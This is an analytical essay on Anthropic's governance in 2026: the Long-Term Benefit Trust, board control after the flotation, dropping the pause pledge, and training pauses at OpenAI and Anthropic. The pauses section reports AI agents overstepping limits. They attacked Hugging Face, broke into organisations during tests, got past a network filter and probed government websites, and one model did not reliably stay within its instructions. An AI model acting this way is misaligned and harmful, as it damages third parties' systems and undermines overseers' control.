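Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They designed their company partly in reaction to OpenAI. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation that could pay investors normally, rather than placing it under a charity's control, and gave an outside group a growing say over its board.

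Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust whose five members own no shares in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and a majority of them within four years of the arrangement's start in 2023. The trustees do not manage the company, and Anthropic did not expect them to interfere with ordinary commercial decisions. They were to deal with rare, extreme questions, such as whether directors were giving enough weight to a catastrophic risk.

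Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic stated in July 2026 that they consult the company when doing so. They are more independent than factory auditors were in Gujarat, but the company they supervise still has a role in selecting them.

Only one of the original five trustees, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remains. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others in October 2026 as Stubbs, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its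 managers, even without owning shares.

The remaining trustees are distinguished, but none is a technical AI safety researcher, as Paul Christiano was when he sat on the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the blogger Zvi calls the trust a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Bernanke may be very good at judging how a board behaves under pressure, but he and the other trustees would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff or an outside evaluator to know whether a model is dangerous.

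### Who can overrule the trustees

According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. They lost that majority when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three trust-appointed directors and three others. By not filling the seat for several months, the trust gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the casting vote on a board that was meant to be able to outvote him.

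Anthropic's flotation in November changed the board again. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which carries an Associated Press report, gives the new arrangement:

| Seats on the board | Before the flotation | After the flotation |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| Chosen by shareholders | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
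| Shared | None | 1: the trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must agree |

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, whose agreement the trust also needs to remove the seventh director. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is a member. An ordinary listed company would need independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's formal power therefore allows a founder to help choose the director who gives the trust its majority.

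Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace directors until enough of them were willing to do it. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss Altman in one vote, but it failed to keep him out. Anthropic's trust would need more steps, which would give staff and investors more time to organise against it.

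*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped to design the trust, described three ways to change it. The trustees and shareholders could amend it together. The trustees and directors could also amend it until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong.

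This kind of failsafe is reasonable, because five people who answer to nobody could also do damage. But its strength depends on numbers and definitions that outsiders could not check for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the agreement might leave the trust with no practical power, even if nobody intended that. In October 2026 the agreement was still unpublished. After finding nothing in the company's certificate that let shareholders override the trust, loops inferred that the mechanism had to be in the agreement. Zvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they vote together.

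One argument for the founders' control is that without it, a fund manager who wanted faster growth could try to replace the directors. Another is that the founders have spent years arguing publicly about AI risk. But the arrangement protects Anthropic's mission much better from investors than from the founders. If the founders change their minds, or persuade themselves that the next model is safer than it is, the trust can object and replace three directors.

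### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, but no regulator or court could enforce the policy. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without them.

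Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so rules based on thresholds were hard to apply. Second, governments had become less willing to regulate AI than it had hoped in 2023. Third, some safeguards at the highest levels, such as security against a determined state, were more than one company could manage alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

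These reasons are serious, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company will then be most tempted to break it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without any single moment triggering an alarm.

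The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead. In his commentary on the filing, Zvi thought the company again clearly had the best model available. Even if he is right, Anthropic might not agree that its lead is significant, and it has a commercial reason to define "significant" strictly. Staff who joined because of the old pledge had to decide whether to accept the change, much as senior employees in the Stanford firms did when a blueprint changed.

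Anthropic's leaders kept another commitment at the risk of losing government business. During their dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, they refused to allow their models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, though no outside body forced them to refuse. They dropped one written restriction and defended another within weeks, so being in writing does not explain why only one survived. They thought that only the second still served its purpose.

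### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

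| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and signs that a new model might have critical hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks, described on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
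| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in extra safeguards | An agent had got past a network filter, and others had probed government websites |

Written rules only partly explain these decisions. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards during development for a model with critical capabilities, which gave its managers a reason to hold back the large run. But Anthropic paused even though it had removed its pledge to do so six months earlier. The old policy might not have required the pause, because the trouble came from badly configured tests as well as the models' abilities.

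Outside pressure is easier to see. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then faced possible lawsuits, questions from Congress and customers who wondered whether they would be next. A company with no interest in preventing an AI catastrophe would also have switched off software that was breaking into other people's computers, so the pauses are weaker evidence of a special commitment to safety than they first appear.

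Leaders could still choose how much to stop and when to restart. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions. The tests were private, so OpenAI could have released the model anyway. The decision to shelve it is better evidence of judgement than the August pauses, although OpenAI had just caused a public scandal and had unusually strong reasons to avoid another.

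None of the completed pauses lasted long. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. A pause of two or three weeks shows that a company can stop, but not that it would stay stopped for six months while a rival took its customers. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Dario Amodei, in a September essay, called for the whole industry to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Zvi reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as making clear that the company will not slow down alone.

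Amodei went further on the day of the IPO. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him promising to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure. He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do. If Anthropic later finds a model unsafe while a competitor is ahead, Amodei's promise will conflict with the company's written policy, and he and his colleagues will decide which to follow.

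### What makes a commitment hard to reverse

OpenAI abandoned its plan to end its charity's control of the company when two officials with legal powers objected. DeepMind's founders had a signed contract but no outside body to oversee it, and Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy by itself. An outside enforcer needs the right to be told about a change, the power to block it, and no stake in the company's growth. It does not have to be hostile or expert.

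Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. They normally need 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's market value is about $2 trillion, so $2 million is about a millionth of the company, and the flotation greatly increased the number of investors who could sue. They would still find it hard to win, because the law protects directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could accept.

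Leaders need enough money to survive keeping a promise, and they need it from people who cannot withdraw it in protest. OpenAI's charity had legal control but depended on Microsoft for computers and on investors for cash. Anthropic is richer, with about $131 billion on hand in June 2026 by Zvi's figures and roughly $79 billion in proceeds from its flotation, according to Hindustan Times. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, reported that Anthropic owed around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it could not cancel. At $45 to $64 billion a year, its cash and flotation proceeds together would cover between three and five years of those payments with no revenue, ignoring other costs and anything it spent after June.

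Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months. The harder problem is that its computers, which cost about a billion dollars a week, would sit idle while rivals caught up. Zvi also reports that the filing presents AI systems that improve their own successors as central to the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without them. A safety pause would probably have to stop work on such systems.

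Staff can enforce a company's commitment faster than any court. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against its work analysing military drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 the researcher Alex Turner tried to stop Google's new military agreement, failed, and resigned. Losing one researcher harmed Google far less than thousands of employees objecting together.

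But OpenAI's staff used the same power to defeat the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Employees defend both their beliefs and their financial interests, and a share sale can make the two hard to separate. Anthropic partly addresses this with a class of shares that gives employees votes on some special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees no longer profit when shares they have given away rise in price, though the charities they chose still do.
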